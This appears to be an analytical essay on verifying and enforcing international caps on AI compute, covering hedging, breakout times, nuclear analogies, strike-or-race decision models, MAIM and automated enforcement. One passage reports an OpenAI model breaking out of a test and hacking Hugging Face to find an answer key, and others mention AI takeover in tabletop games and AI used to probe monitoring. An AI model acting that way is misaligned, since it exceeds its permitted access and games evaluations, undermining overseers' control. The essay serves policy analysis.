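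Japan is Levite's leading example, and Narang counts it among the states that want insurance. Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and accepts IAEA inspections. It also enriches uranium, launches solid-fuel rockets and owns about 45 tonnes of plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel, with about 9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than 1,000 bombs. A 1969 Foreign Ministry policy paper recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons while not possessing them for the time being.

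The plutonium also has a civilian explanation. Japan has little fuel of its own and planned to use the plutonium in reactors. Its official policy is to hold none without a specified purpose, but the reactor plans slipped repeatedly and the stock stayed large. A compute cap that allowed chips for expected customers could permit a similar stockpile, because an owner can always forecast more customers.

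Commentators often say Japan could build a bomb in six months to a year, but an internal government study reported by the newspaper Sankei in 2006 estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five years.

Scholars call this capacity to build a bomb nuclear latency, and they disagree about whether it makes a state safer. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) finds that it can deter enemies but can also set off conflicts and arms races. Fuhrmann argues that it deters better when the state visibly refrains from building a weapon. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) argues that a state close to a bomb can threaten more credibly to build one but has more trouble convincing others that it won't.

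Japan has stayed close to a nuclear bomb for decades without building one or provoking an attack. The American promise to defend Japan may explain this better than its plutonium stockpile does. Neither the United States nor China would have such a protector under a compute cap, so Japan's experience is probably a better guide to how a smaller American ally would behave if it feared that the United States might abandon the cap.

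### What hedging would look like under a compute cap

The times in the table follow from earlier estimates. For example, the first building at Abilene took 16 months. Subtracting the three months after the first racks arrived gives 13 months for a data-centre shell.

| Hedge | Time it could save | Ordinary explanation | Could an inspector tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve chips | Years with few other chips, weeks with a million | Spares for failed chips | Partly |
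| Spare power and data-centre shells | About 13 months | Room for growth | Rarely |
| Research teams kept on permitted work | Up to 5.5 months after a long pause | The permitted work itself | No |
| Algorithms studied but not used | Nearly 9 months, for a tenfold gain with 100,000 chips | Cheaper services, or science | Only with access to the research |
| Chip factories beyond civilian need | 7 months if running rather than idle | Phones, cars, expected demand | Partly |

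**Reserve chips** are the easiest hedge to judge because inspectors can compare the reserve with the number of chips that fail. At the 13% annual failure rate assumed earlier, an owner with a million working chips would need about 130,000 replacements a year. A reserve of 300,000 would last more than two years, and inspectors could reasonably ask what it was for.

Buildings are harder to judge, and an agreement might create spare ones. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a proposed treaty against superintelligence, would gather chips into inspected facilities. It expects countries to find their large data centres within days or weeks, but some of the receiving facilities might need more capacity before the chips could move. The old sites would keep their power connections and cooling unless someone removed them, so a party could comply fully and end up with twice the floor space it needed.

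Inspectors can check what a research team is doing, but not why its employer keeps it together. Keeping a team together would hardly be suspicious under Plan A, since AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leading developers. Catching up would keep many teams in practice and slow the loss of know-how described earlier.

Whether research on unused algorithms counts as hedging or cheating depends on the agreement's wording. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would forbid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. A team that studied a powerful new training method could break that rule without using the method. Under Plan A, the same work would be a legal hedge if the company published it.

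A large logic chip plant has an obvious civilian use, since phones need advanced logic chips too. Factories for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are more revealing because nearly all of their output goes into AI chips. Inspectors looking for excess capacity should start there, although an owner could still say it expected the cap to rise.

### Why inspectors cannot see intentions

Volpe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley applies to AI, classify weapons technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, a close look exposes many other secrets.

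Military uranium enrichment is hard to distinguish from civilian enrichment, but enrichment has few uses, so states could admit inspectors without revealing much about the rest of their forces. Warships are one of many kinds of ship, but their guns and armour made them easy to recognise from outside. Agreements have mostly failed where a technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, as with cyber weapons and drones, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the same for AI.

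That prediction fits AI chips only in part. Integration is high, but a large training cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, and the traffic between its racks differs enormously from the traffic needed to answer questions. A compute cap also doesn't require inspectors to separate military from civilian work, because it forbids large training runs no matter who orders them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism applies better to those devices than to data centres.

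It does apply to hedging, however. The same building shell can serve future customers or a breakout, and its owner may not have decided which.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms control agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the monitored state becomes easier to defeat. The paper argues that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown its military weaknesses, but the great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

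Their model describes when a state that might secretly arm would keep to a deal without inspections. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is:

chance of punishment × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming

chance of punishment = λ + τ(1 − λ)

λ is the chance that one round of arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The value of the deal is what the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, and this is the most the rival can offer for compliance. The expected gain from arming is proportional to λ.

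This model can represent hedging as a higher λ, because a well-prepared party is more likely to finish before anyone responds. With invented values of 10% for λ and 20% for τ, the chance of punishment is 28%. If hedging raises λ to 30%, the expected gain triples but the chance of punishment rises only to 44%. For the chance of punishment to triple as well, τ would have to rise from 20% to 77%, if nothing else changed. That would probably require much more intrusive inspections.

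Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when arming succeeds, but a developer could finish a dangerous AI model without telling anyone. They also assume that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Under a compute cap, a company that built capacity ahead of demand could easily cause one.

Daley points out that monitoring AI chips could reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve national security. Even records of chip outages could show how reliable the network is. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from such secrets and let the inspected state check what they collected. That separation may be possible when inspectors only need proof that nobody has run a large training job. But to assess hedging, inspectors need to measure the speed of mobilisation,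 which the state wants to conceal.

### Should an agreement allow reserves?

The argument for allowing hedges is that a party with its own reserve has less to fear from a rival's defection. The table compares four cases in which Country A leaves the agreement and Country B starts its own programme after an invented delay of six weeks. Each country needs 12 months without a hedge and 3.7 months with one, as in the example of the 435,000 chips.

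| Who has hedged | First to finish | Lead over the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A, after 12 months | 1.5 months |
| Only A | A, after 3.7 months | 9.8 months |
| Only B | B, after 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
| Both | A, after 3.7 months | 1.5 months |

If B has hedged and A has not, defecting leaves A worse off, because B overtakes it. If both have hedged, A gains only six weeks. Each country is therefore better off hedging whatever the other does, and a ban on hedges would be hard to enforce because inspectors can't recognise most of them. An agreement that openly allowed equal reserves could at least keep one side from quietly getting far ahead.

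The same table also supports the case against hedging. A's lead is the same whether both countries hedge or neither does, but if both hedge, others have 8.3 fewer months to stop the breakout. If the model itself were the danger, B's ability to catch up would not help, and a second country racing to build one would make things worse. Shorter breakout times also make a first strike more tempting.

One country's hedge can also lead others to hedge. South Korean politicians have long pointed to Japan's right to reprocess nuclear fuel when asking for the same right. Under a compute cap, doubts about the agreement would similarly lead governments to hedge. If a government shared the AI 2040 team's doubts that the team's own deal would last until 2040, it would be imprudent not to prepare for the deal to end.

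Plan A divides its stored reserve proportionally rather than equally, so the reserve would restore the ten-to-one American lead if the two powers destroyed each other's active data centres. Other countries would also fall behind, because by Forethought's figures they would hold 45% of the active compute in 2040 but only 12% of the reserve.

The split would also produce very different breakout times. With a hypothetical reserve of a million H100-equivalents, America's 800,000 could complete a training run on Astra's scale in about five weeks, while China's 80,000 would need a year.

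The reserve would reassure Washington that it could recover its lead if the deal collapsed, which might make it more willing to let China catch up in the meantime. But *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality in AI, though not an agreement that enshrined American superiority. A reserve split ten to one would come close to enshrining it. Equal reserves would suit China better, but another commentator expects the United States to insist on staying ahead.

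A critic of AI Futures Project's plan worries that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips, such as China, could gain by provoking the destruction of everyone's chips. A reserve that restored the American lead would make this less tempting for China, but could make it tempting for an American government that regretted giving up its lead.

A permitted reserve would be less dangerous if it were slow to use. Restarting the chips in a sealed cluster took 49 days in the middle case. If both hedged countries had to keep their chips under such seals, each would need about 5.3 months to break out instead of 3.7. A country that left first would still gain only six weeks, and others would have seven more weeks to stop it.

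## Incentives to strike or race first when breakout times are short

Preparations that one government regards as insurance can look to its rival like the start of a breakout, and the rival may decide to act first. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of danger in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

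### From surprise attack to a race to rearm

Schelling's argument rests on four premises:

1. Both sides would rather have no attack at all.
2. If there is going to be an attack, each would rather make it than suffer it.
3. Neither can be sure what the other intends.
4. Each knows that the other is in the same position.

The second and third premises give each side some reason to attack on a small suspicion. The fourth strengthens that reason, because each side must also consider that the other might attack out of fear. So two governments that both want peace can end up at war. The argument fails if the second premise is false. This is why missile submarines had a calming effect, since a country that can hit back after the worst possible attack gains little by going first.

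Schelling's "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", a 1962 article in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that destroying the world's weapons would not by itself guarantee stability, because people would still know how to make them and a serious crisis could start a race to rearm. If the first country to finish a few weapons could use them to stop the other from rearming, a short head start would decide the outcome, and each side would have to start rearming at the first sign that the other had. If a head start of a few weeks made little difference, both could wait to find out what was happening.

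A compute cap would create a similar situation, since the chips and the know-how would still exist. The second premise is the doubtful one for AI. Going first matters most if the winner could disable the loser's AI projects or its nuclear forces. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a follow-up to *Superintelligence Strategy*, says that complete power over the world would probably require undermining nuclear deterrence, and calls that a high bar. But a leader who sees even a one-in-five chance that a rival will manage it has a strong reason to hurry.

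### A small decision model

Suppose a government suspects that its rival is breaking out of a cap. If a strike would certainly stop the breakout, the government should strike when:

chance that the rival is breaking out × chance that waiting is fatal × loss > cost of striking

Waiting is fatal if the rival finishes before anything else can stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 10% chance that its rival is cheating and, if so, an 80% chance that waiting is fatal. If the loss is 100 when waiting is fatal and 5 from a strike, the expected loss from waiting is 8, so the government strikes even though it thinks the rival is probably innocent. If a longer breakout time cuts the chance that waiting is fatal to 20%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 2 and the government waits. The longer breakout time raises the level of suspicion that justifies a strike from about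 6% to 25%.

The 10% suspicion could easily come from a false alarm. In a hypothetical 1,000 years of monitoring, the rival starts a breakout in ten of them. The monitors catch nine of the ten, but they also raise a false alarm in 8% of the other years, or 79 times. Only 9 of the 88 alarms are real, which is about 10%. A government facing the short breakout time that struck on every alarm would attack an innocent rival 79 times.

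Better monitors that raised a false alarm in only 1% of innocent years would produce about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones. That would prevent most of the mistaken strikes, but the chance that any given alarm signaled a real breakout would rise to 47%, high enough to justify a strike under either breakout time.

A government can also be led to strike by the fear that its rival, itself afraid, will strike first. In the case with the longer breakout time, the expected loss from waiting is 2. If there is a 10% chance that the rival will strike first, and striking before it does would avoid damage worth 40, waiting adds another 4 to the expected loss. The total of 6 exceeds the loss from striking, even though the government has learned nothing new about a breakout.

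A government can race instead of striking. Suppose that racing adds a loss of 4, because it ends the agreement and rushes dangerous research. Suppose also that it cuts the chance that the rival's breakout is fatal from 80% to 30% if breakout is quick, or from 20% to 10% if breakout takes longer, and that striking a nuclear-armed rival adds a loss of 50 rather than 5. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, with suspicion at 10% and no fear of being struck first.

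| Situation | Wait | Strike | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short breakout, weak rival | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Short breakout, nuclear-armed rival | 8 | 50 | 7 |
| Long breakout, weak rival | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Long breakout, nuclear-armed rival | 2 | 50 | 5 |

On these numbers, a short breakout time leads to a strike against a weak rival and a race against a nuclear-armed one. Once the race convinces the nuclear-armed rival that a breakout is under way, its own expected loss is 80 if it waits, 50 if it strikes and 34 if it races. It would probably race, but even striking a nuclear power would now look better than waiting.

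### What Iran shows

In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated in June that Iran's stock could yield enough for nine bombs in three weeks. Israel attacked on 13 June, and American bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June.

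Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had taken steps towards weaponizing it, and might have a weapon within months. He also cited Iran's growing missile force. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but President Trump said he thought it was very close to having one.

This looks like the first row of the table, with disputed evidence of a breakout, little time and a rival without nuclear weapons. The timing fits less well. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at about twelve days in early 2023 and at one or two weeks in July 2024, and neither country bombed the enrichment plants then. The expected loss from attacking changed much more over those two years. Israel damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia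 whose rockets had been one of Iran's main ways to retaliate. If waiting has an expected loss of 8, striking becomes the better choice when its expected loss falls from 10 to 5, even if breakout time stays the same.

Several other events help explain the date. Trump's two-month deadline for talks had just passed, and the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel attacked. The Hamas attack of October 2023 had also made Israeli leaders less willing to tolerate threats. Iran's short breakout time was probably essential to the case for attacking, but it does not explain why Israel attacked when it did.

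The strikes did not settle the question they were meant to, because inspectors then lost track of the uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones (Vogt and Kollars, 2026, *Data Center Warfare*). In March, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another facility in Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens more targets belonging to American companies.

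The war has been expensive even against a much weaker opponent. By October it had heavily depleted American munitions, including high-end missile interceptors, according to CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*. A state that survives a strike also has more reason to want the forbidden weapon and less reason to admit inspectors, which the model leaves out by assuming that a strike ends the matter.

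### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep AI rivals in check. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They predict that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance should expect sabotage from its rivals, because large AI projects are exposed and easy to damage. They also recommend MAIM as a deterrent, because if every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to make such a bid. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack the power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

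The threat of attack deters a violator only if rivals can find and stop its project before it finishes. A short breakout time makes that threat less credible and gives rivals a reason to attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

An AI breakout is harder to detect than a nuclear missile launch. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of AI Futures Project's plan, points out that radar could tell each superpower whether the other had launched. A warning of an AI breakout would depend on the judgement of experts who often disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that large projects are hard to hide from spies and that inspections could reassure rivals. Their argument is convincing for a site with a million chips, but less so for a new training method that a few researchers have tested on a small cluster.

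States would also have to agree on what triggers sabotage. The paper treats fully automated AI research, in which systems improve their successors without people, as the kind of project most worth stopping. This narrows the problem but doesn't give states a threshold they can observe. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research by August 2026. A rival that waited for 100% might be too late, but if it acted at 50%, it would be attacking an ordinary company doing what its competitors do.

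The most serious objection is that a strike could escalate into war. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of CNAS, urges the United States to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence first. yam News reported that at an event in September, Stokes discussed options from diplomacy and cyber operations up to military strikes on Chinese data centres, and acknowledged that such options could lead to full-scale war. The arms analyst William Hartung called it reckless to risk war between nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for such a system. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American territory as well as bases in Asia. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and said the aim was to deter an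 attack. Still, given the risk of escalation, a cost of 50 in the model may be too low.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree on a ladder of escalation, use cyberattacks before bombs, and build data centres away from cities. These steps would make a limited attack easier to recognise as limited. They would not help much if the victim thought the attack was the start of a larger war, or believed that losing the AI race would be as bad as losing a war. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls the whole scheme unrealistic and recommends making AI infrastructure harder to disable instead. That would reduce the temptation to strike, but it would also protect a government that was actually breaking out.

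### How much time a strike would buy

Even a successful attack might achieve little. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models strikes on computing power and estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. Destroying up to 90% of a country's existing AI chips has little effect in the model, because companies keep installing new ones at a growing rate. At their most effective, attacks on chip factories delay progress nearly ten times as long. But that advantage fades once a country has installed most of the chips it needs, which is also when the evidence of danger is likely to be clearest.

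In every scenario in the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years. The defender can also nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories if its government gives the leading developer 90% of the surviving chips and stops using them to serve customers. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, this reallocation might even leave the developer with more chips than it had before.

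The model assumes that the defender keeps racing and keeps receiving at least some replacement chips. A production cap would limit those replacements. With no new supply, a country that lost 90% of its chips would need ten times as long for the same training run. Strict production limits therefore make a strike more effective, which strengthens both deterrence and the temptation to attack.

Such an attack would be much harder for China than for the United States. China would have to hit more sites, farther from home, and attacking the factories would damage its own supply of foreign chips. An attacker would need to hit several dozen targets in either country, which would make it difficult to present the attack as a limited measure. If the attack delayed the rival by only two years, the rival would have strong reasons to resume in secret during that time.

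### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to make such an attack possible without a world war. It combines data centres hosted abroad with chips that need the rival's regular permission to run, which AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize or disable the other's new chips, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before it.

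Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that troops might not need to bomb anything, because staff at a site about to be captured would probably destroy the chips themselves. He hopes this would make the operation an "off-ramp" from a world war, but accepts that it could still lead to one.

The arrangement matters because Plan A lets the stock of chips grow for years, so if the deal then failed, a breakout could take only days or weeks. In his critique for Forethought, Tom Davidson identifies three conditions that would have to be met.

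Detection would have to be very fast, because if it took several days, the violator might already have finished or copied its model weights and research to another site before losing its data centres. Davidson also worries that a violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to find weaknesses in the monitoring, and suggests that every AI system should have safeguards against helping with this. One commenter on Forethought's post doubts that progress could be so fast, because an experiment that takes a week still takes a week however many chips are available. A breakout could then take months rather than days, but that would still be too fast for governments that needed most of a year to respond.

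Other countries would also have to destroy a violator's data centres quickly. The violator could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips beforehand and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson proposes banning a country's forces from anywhere near its own data centres. A third AI power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, China might be able to reach some European data centres that the United States could not. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe together could carry out a breakout that the United States could not stop.

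Davidson's greatest concern is that governments would not act even if they could. Fear of retaliation deters a country from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter a country from punishing a violator, since the violator would destroy its data centres in return. The economic damage would be certain and immediate, while the danger from the breakout would still be in dispute. Destroying only data centres would not be enough, because factories and robots could soon replace them. By the late 2030s in the scenario, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia got export controls on its chips lifted, and expects far stronger lobbying against such destruction.

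Kokotajlo proposes to meet the first challenge with transparency. Research data centres would publish logs of their work in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot something alarming almost at once instead of waiting for a monthly audit. This would help against a violator that kept publishing honest logs, and one that falsified them or cut them off would at least have to do so while many hostile experts were watching.

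As for whether governments would be willing to carry out the threat, Kokotajlo accepts that doing so would cause enormous losses and says it should. If the losses were small, governments might threaten destruction over tariffs, whereas large losses would lead them to use it only against something they feared more. The drawback, in the decision model, is that larger losses require a government to be surer of a breakout before it acts. If carrying out the threat means a loss of 40, and waiting during a breakout leads to a loss of 100 80% of the time, a government should act only once it is at least 50% sure that a breakout is happening. It might not become that sure within the two weeks that Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion could take in 2033.

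Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat could fail. In one example, a new American president favours AI, companies claim to have made it safe, and other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies. The United States calls their bluff. Kokotajlo argues that the world would still have gained several years of slower progress and public scrutiny. This is a reasonable argument for choosing Plan A over an unrestricted race, but a weaker one for choosing it over a limit on the number of chips. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version of the chip limit very reasonable.

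AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises on these choices. Most began a few months before AI could automate AI research, and they usually turned into races between countries and between companies. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went better on average. But in roughly two of these, the countries limited compute without making research transparent. A new American administration later dropped the limits, and a very fast race ended with AI taking over. The games are weak evidence because the group designed them itself, but they include cases where an agreement ended in a race without a strike.

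### Taking the decision away from people

Davidson suggests automating the response as a possible remedy for hesitation. As the stock of chips grew, highly reliable AI systems would bomb a violator's data centres whenever they detected a breach, without human approval. A violator could then no longer hope to gain three days while a frightened president deliberated.

The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose each country's system has a 0.1% chance of a false trigger each month. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of the two fires by mistake is:

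1 − 0.999^240 ≈ 21%

If one country's automatic system attacks in error and the other's treats the attack as a breach and responds, both countries lose their data centres. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. An automatic system would have no officer to make that judgement, and breaches of an AI agreement would be harder to define than missile launches.

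The trigger would itself be a target, because anyone who could fake a breach, including a third country or an AI system that had escaped human control, could cripple the two largest economies at once. The trigger would also require governments to trust an AI system with bombs in order to enforce an agreement that exists partly because they don't trust AI. Trump and Xi have reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which suggests they are reluctant to give AI that role.

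A safer version would automate only responses that people can reverse. If monitoring stopped or a country refused an inspection, the chips' permission to run could lapse automatically, and leaders would decide whether to restore it. A mistake would interrupt services for days, which could be serious for hospitals, but it would not destroy buildings that take over a year to replace. This would not stop a violator that had already disabled the mechanism, so people would still have to decide whether to use force.

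### What would lower the pressure

A longer breakout time gives leaders more time to check an alarm, but an extra 49 days from sealed chips helps little if governments spend them disputing who can call a meeting. Hardening a few permitted data centres would also make a first strike less useful without giving their owner many more chips.

Raising an agreement's limits in small steps, with a pause to test each new generation of models, would also help, because no single step would give either side a decisive lead. The risk is that a violator could advance through small breaches, none serious enough to justify destroying data centres. Schelling called this salami tactics. In Kokotajlo's example, a company develops a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, and its government allows it even though some experts consider it dangerous. Kokotajlo expects the other power to respond with tariffs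 or other diplomatic pressure.

Incident channels matter because AI systems can cause alarming accidents by themselves. Kokotajlo recalls that in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. If the model had entered a Chinese data centre during a crisis, Beijing could have mistaken the intrusion for the kind of sabotage that MAIM predicts. A quick call, backed by logs that the other side could check, might prevent retaliation. But a violator could use such calls to stall, so the agreement should set a deadline for inspection.

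Agreed intermediate responses would give governments options between waiting and attacking. Suppose that suspending a suspect's chip permissions adds a loss of 1 but cuts the chance that waiting is fatal from 80% to 30%. With suspicion at 10%, the expected loss is 4, compared with 5 for striking, 7 for racing and 8 for waiting. The table sketches a possible sequence of these responses.

| Evidence | Response | Time to reverse it |
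|---|---|---|
| Unexplained gap in monitoring | Call, then inspection within three days | None |
| Refused inspection | Suspend chip deliveries and research permits | Days |
| Signs of a forbidden run | Let all the party's chip permissions lapse | Days to weeks |
| Confirmed run on chips that still work | Disable or destroy the site | Over a year |

Plan A has no fixed sequence of this kind. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan leaves disputes over dangerous research to a majority vote of nations, weighted by bargaining power. It also doubts that either government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing the rules. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even the loose version was better than no deal. The incident channel that the United States and China announced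 in September 2026 could be used for the call in the first row, but the inspection and the steps below it would still have to be negotiated.
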